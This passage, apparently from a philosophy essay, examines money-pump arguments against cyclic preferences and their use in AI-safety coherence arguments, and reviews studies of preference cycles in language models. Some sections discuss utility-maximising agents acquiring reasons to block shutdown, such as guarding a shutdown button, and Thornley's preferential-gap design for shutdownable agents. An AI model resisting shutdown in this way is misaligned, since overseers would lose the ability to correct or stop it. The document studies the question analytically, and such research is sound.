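Johanna Thoma develops a related objection in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), but her target is Independence rather than Acyclicity. Her example is Frieda, who prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose there are a hundred lottery tickets, and Frieda gets nothing if one of the first eighty-nine comes up. Otherwise she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of the remaining eleven tickets. Before the draw, she wants to choose the gamble if she gets the choice. But once she faces it, she prefers the certain million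 and takes it. She would therefore pay in advance to commit herself to the gamble.

Thoma asks which of Frieda's attitudes we should judge her by. If Frieda's ends include her attitudes to the gambles open to her when she acts, she will change course, but we can't show that this is irrational. If only her attitudes to final outcomes count, we can criticize her for paying, but she could avoid paying by following her original plan, without giving up her preferences. So she doesn't have to do anything irrational on either view.

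The objection also applies to the upfront pump. In the backward induction, the agent takes C at node 3 because it prefers C among the options open there. But we judge that the agent did badly by comparing A− with A, which was open at the start. Gustafsson sees no problem in holding the agent to both standards. They never conflict for agents that satisfy expected utility theory, so an agent whose preferences force it to violate one of them is irrational, as the money pump was meant to show. This answers the charge that the standards are inconsistent, but it doesn't explain why every agent should accept both. Thoma argues that no single view of an agent's ends supports both.

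Rabinowicz doubted in 2000 that exploitation proves irrationality. He considered someone who has good reason to expect a brainwashing that will make them too sceptical about some claim. They may reasonably be more confident in the claim now than they expect to be later. Although their present beliefs are sensible, a persistent bookmaker can use the difference to sell them bets that guarantee a loss, even if they foresee the scheme. He acknowledged a gap in the analogy, since an agent with cyclic preferences doesn't expect its preferences to get worse. But he thought that cyclic preferences could also have good grounds, for instance when the agent compares options on many criteria, and that bad consequences alone might not be enough to show that they are irrational.

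He didn't think that rationality required resoluteness either. In his view, an agent should consider only plans it expects it would carry out if it adopted them. In the upfront pump, an agent with enough self-control can therefore plan to keep A, while one that expects to give in at node 3 may rationally pay. Self-control is desirable, but whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when making it.

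### Judging a series of choices

Chrisoula Andreou agrees with Gustafsson that a rational agent doesn't pay, but she defends cyclic preferences. Andreou (2015) argued that Warren Quinn's (1990) puzzle of the self-torturer reveals a neglected dimension of instrumental rationality. The self-torturer can earn money by turning up a device that causes him pain. He always prefers the next setting to the current one, but he prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last, with terrible pain and a fortune.

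In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) discusses the solution in Andreou's book *Choosing Well* (2023). People compare outcomes with one another and also sort them into categories such as "good" and "terrible". Andreou holds that a series of choices should not leave an agent in a worse category than the agent could have reached. The self-torturer therefore has to stop somewhere, even though he would prefer to go one setting further.

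Categories don't settle every money pump, because A and A− may both be great. Andreou therefore adds the principle that it is irrational to end up with an option that is just like another available option except worse in one respect. This rules out A−, but it is the kind of broad principle that Gustafsson avoided. If someone offers an agent ever larger sums without end, the agent could have had more wherever it stops, so Andreou's principle would make it irrational whatever it did.

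Thoma thinks Andreou doesn't need the categories. An agent could apply the Uncovered-Choice Rule to the whole series of choices, which would exclude A− and permit A, B and C. It would then have to act against its preferences at some point. It might keep A at node 3 although it prefers C, or refuse to pay at node 1 and take B although it prefers A−. Thoma finds this no more problematic than a single choice among A, B and C, where an agent with cyclic preferences has to pick something it likes less than another available option. However, she thinks preferences summarize an agent's attitudes to particular features, such as pain and money, and that the summary can be wrong, so she doesn't regard preferences as the final standard.

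Her comparison is a good reply to the claim that choosing against a preference is always irrational. But in a single choice among A, B and C, the agent has to pass up something it prefers to what it chooses, whereas at node 3 it can avoid this by taking C. So the comparison works at node 3 only if B still matters after the agent has refused it, and Decision-Tree Separability implies that B no longer matters.

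Much of the disagreement is about that principle. Someone who rejects it can let an agent keep its cyclic preferences, but must sometimes tell it not to act on them. At node 3, the agent would have to turn down an option it prefers because of choices it has already made, even though no later offers follow. Gustafsson instead says that the agent should not have had those preferences.

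## Coherence arguments about AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Gustafsson uses money pumps to judge preferences. AI safety researchers have also used them to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Their reasoning, the coherence argument, has three steps:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, some series of offers will exploit it.
2. Being exploitable makes an agent less competent. Developers, competition between systems, and AI agents that correct themselves will therefore remove exploitable behaviour.
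3. So capable AI agents will satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximise expected utility. They will choose as if they gave every outcome a numerical value and picked the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, sketched a coherence argument about AI agents in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed it in 2015. The argument's conclusion matters for safety because an agent that maximises a fixed utility function will often have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Gustafsson's upfront money pump supports the first step of the argument, but only for cyclic preferences.

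### A planner with three criteria

Suppose an AI agent books deliveries for a company. It scores each plan on speed, cheapness and reliability, and between any two plans, it prefers the one that scores higher on more criteria. Gustafsson credits a similar example to a 1954 paper by May. In the table, A− is plan A with an added fee that lowers its cheapness score by 0.1.

| Plan | Speed | Cheapness | Reliability |
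|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A− | 3 | 1.9 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on speed and price, B beats C on speed and reliability, and C beats A on price and reliability. The agent's preferences are therefore cyclic, although the rule behind them looks reasonable.

The agent has already booked plan A. The carrier offers to leave the booking alone for a fee. If the agent refuses, the carrier will offer a free switch to B, and if it refuses again, a free switch to C. The agent would accept C, since C beats A. Refusing B would therefore lead to C, so the agent would accept B, which beats C. Refusing to pay would then lead to B, so the agent pays the fee, because A− (plan A with the fee paid) beats B on speed and cheapness. The carrier could charge almost ten times as much, because A− still beats B on cheapness as long as the fee is less than a full point.

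An agent that added up the scores would refuse to pay, because A− totals only 5.9, while plans A, B and C each total 6. It would be indifferent between those three.

The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that arbitrarily small payments need not exist. If the planner counted cheapness only in whole points, the smallest possible fee would leave A with scores of 3, 1 and 1. A would then beat B on speed, lose on reliability and tie on cheapness, so the agent would have no reason to pay. For such cases, Gustafsson proposes charging a chance of the fee. If the agent compares average scores, a one-in-ten chance of losing a point has the same effect as a certain loss of 0.1. The post counters that arbitrarily low probabilities need not exist either, because producing them requires a physical method. But anyone can arrange a one-in-ten chance, so this objection protects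 only agents with extremely weak preferences.

### What foresight changes

Gustafsson's upfront money pump removes foresight as a defence against exploitation. That defence had looked especially good for AI agents, since the coherence argument is about systems that plan well. But the pump works only on agents that look ahead, so anyone who expects it to put pressure on an AI system has to assume that the system already looks ahead.

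The pump also assumes that the agent knows every offer in advance. Gustafsson needs this assumption to show that the preferences are irrational, but it matters less for predicting how AI systems will turn out. Real systems often won't know which offers are coming, and a developer whose agent keeps losing money will want to fix it whether or not the losses prove irrationality. So the standard pump is still relevant to predicting how AI systems will turn out, even though it fails as an argument about rationality.

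In forum discussions of money pumps, some people reply that an agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that completes a pump. With this policy, the planner would not pay the fee, but it would switch to B, which it likes less than A−. If it instead refused all trades, it would keep A but would also have to turn down honest offers of plans it prefers.

Defenders of these policies accept that they can lead to losses, but answer that an agent that changes its preferences also has to give up something it cares about. They add that an agent that forecasts well could usually avoid traders who want to exploit it, so its losses might be small compared with its gains.

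### Preferential gaps and the other axioms

The coherence argument needs all four axioms of expected utility theory, but no money pump establishes one of them, Continuity. Gustafsson offers only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" for it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It will then pay the same fee to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of C as to avoid a chance a thousand times smaller. This is odd, but each fee buys the agent a lower risk of C. An AI system that regarded some catastrophe as infinitely bad might behave this way, and it's not obvious that training would prevent it.

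Much of the recent debate has been about Completeness. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using preferential gaps to design an agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. Suppose the agent shuts down in outcome A and keeps running in outcome B. If the agent were indifferent between them, it would prefer B+, a slightly better version of B, to A. It would then use resources to make B+ more likely, for instance by protecting the button from being pressed. With a preferential gap, the agent can lack a preference between A and either B or B+, so it has no reason to do this.

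John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that gaps lead agents to follow strictly dominated strategies, which are plans that give them something they like less than another available plan would. An agent with a gap between B and both A and A− might swap A for B, and then B for A−, which it likes less than A. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up A, it would keep B when offered A−, and since it has no preference between those two, it never has to choose against a preference. The delivery planner, however, can keep plan A only by turning down C, which it prefers.

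Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turned this idea into a formal choice rule. The agent picks any plan that is acceptable at the time of choosing and that no other such plan previously dominated. Petersen proved that an agent using this rule with backward induction avoids sure losses and does not pass up sure gains, even when chance events affect the outcome. Gustafsson could object that the rule violates Decision-Tree Separability by considering options the agent can no longer get, though it uses them only to break ties.

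The proofs also assume that if an agent likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next, it does not strictly prefer the last to the first. Gustafsson's two extensions of the upfront pump can establish this condition without Completeness. Bossert and Suzumura showed that preferences satisfy it exactly when filling in their gaps could produce a complete and transitive ranking. So even if capable agents avoid all the preferences that the upfront pump and its extensions exploit, their preferences may still have gaps, and Thornley's design remains possible.

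Another worry is that the agent would gradually close the gaps in its preferences, and might eventually behave as if they were complete, because it has to keep respecting its past choices. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. Petersen proved that when agents meet choices they had never considered, no gaps close unless new options appear. If new options appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the process can go.

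Critics replied that an agent choosing a whole plan at the start faces the same problem when it makes that choice. Some also argued that an equally capable agent with complete preferences would usually be simpler to build. This second argument doesn't dispute the proofs, but it is relevant to the prediction because training may not produce agents with gaps in their preferences, even if those gaps don't make them exploitable.

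### Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation

Gustafsson does not defend the second step of the coherence argument, which is a claim about how AI systems will develop. He writes that his argument does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects, and he does not assume that money pumps are likely. His Principle of Preferential Invulnerability rules out preferences that would cause trouble in even one possible situation, whereas training can only respond to situations that arise or that developers think to test.

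An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the relevant goods. The carrier in the example also has to convince the planner that it will make the later offers in the right order. Someone in that position could often make more money by lying about delivery times, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent against lies. Gustafsson does discuss the suggestion that pumps would do little harm because competition between exploiters would drive down their prices. He replies that the victims would still lose their money.

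Company boards give some reason to doubt that competition removes cyclic preferences. If one director ranks three proposals A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Boards still vote by majority in competitive markets, presumably because exploiters rarely take advantage of these cycles or because voting has benefits that outweigh the losses.

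Removing preference cycles also takes effort that developers could spend making the system better at finance or at detecting fraud. An agent with a detailed picture of the world cannot feasibly calculate expected utilities exactly, so a real system can at best approximate the ideal.

An AI system might not want to remove cycles from its successor either. Suppose it has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, even though its designer prefers C.

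These points are consistent with a weaker prediction. Competitive pressure and training will probably push AI agents away from patterns that people often exploit, but much less strongly away from patterns that only an unusual series of offers would reveal.

Even the full conclusion of Gustafsson's argument would predict little by itself. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. We can still describe it as maximising utility if we suppose it values a banana most at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Gustafsson rules out many such descriptions by limiting what an agent may rationally care about. But that limit is also a norm, and a trained system may care about things the limit excludes. To predict the system's behaviour, we would need to know what it values. Andrews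 (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that coherent values could also be bad ones.

### Cycles in language models' choices

Researchers can now look for preference cycles directly by asking language models to choose between pairs of options. If a model picked at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would produce a cycle.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. The probability of a cycle in their preferences fell sharply with model size, to below 1% for the largest models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this held when models had to carry out the tasks they chose. It gave 20 models from ten providers 900 pairs of Quora-style questions and 720 pairs of work tasks from a range of occupations. On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). On the work tasks, the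 trend was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured an option because of its position in the prompt.

These results fit the coherence argument's conclusion but give little support to its explanation. Models might produce fewer cycles because they understand the options better or answer less randomly, without any pressure from exploitation.

Other tests found more inconsistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on twelve sets of moral scenarios each, varying how serious the scenarios were and their order. A single ranking of moral principles could explain the model's choices in 36 of the 60 cases. The model applied its ranking decisively, making the same choice at least nine times in ten, in only eight of those 36. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its twelve sets fitting a single ranking.

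In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models judged long answers to questions. GPT-4o's judgements formed cycles in 4.7% of the cases that could reveal one, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge's verdicts are not necessarily its preferences, but a developer who trains another model on those verdicts could pass the cycles on to that model.

Extra training does not always make a model's choices more transitive. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models, which mostly made transitive choices. Violations occurred only in versions that Meta had adapted for chat or for following instructions.

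Models with few preference cycles can still have other problems. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared a fixed statement with a series of steadily better options. A coherent model should favour the option more with each improvement. The models generally moved in the right direction, but on average they did so without a reversal in only 59.5% of tests.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may switch between several coherent rankings, which produce an apparent cycle only when researchers combine its answers. Suppose a model adopts the ranking of one of the three directors, chosen at random, in each conversation. Across many conversations, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A about two-thirds of the time each. But if it keeps the same ranking throughout a conversation, the upfront pump won't work on it. With the first director's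 ranking it refuses all three offers and keeps A, with the second's it takes B, and with the third's it takes C. Each time it gets its favourite option and pays nothing.

Cycles in pooled answers do not show that anyone could exploit the model, but there is some more direct evidence that models can be exploited. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' intransitive preferences were open to money pumps. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning against models' probability forecasts for events based on stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the prompt could increase tenfold. But those bets exploit inconsistent beliefs, so they don't show whether the models have cyclic preferences.

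Developers may also train for coherence before anyone exploits their models. Andrews proposes penalising a model during training when no utility function could explain its choices. Developers could generate the test problems automatically and would need no human feedback. Andrews also cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the four axioms but far fewer when models reasoned more before answering. If developers adopted such penalties, AI systems could become more coherent even if money pumps never occurred outside the laboratory.

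To test the upfront pump itself, an experimenter would need to find three options over which a model has cyclic preferences within a single conversation, then describe every offer before making the first. A refusal to pay would not by itself show that the model's preferences were coherent. The experimenter would still have to make the remaining offers, because a model that refused the fee and then took option C might have cyclic preferences but not have looked ahead.
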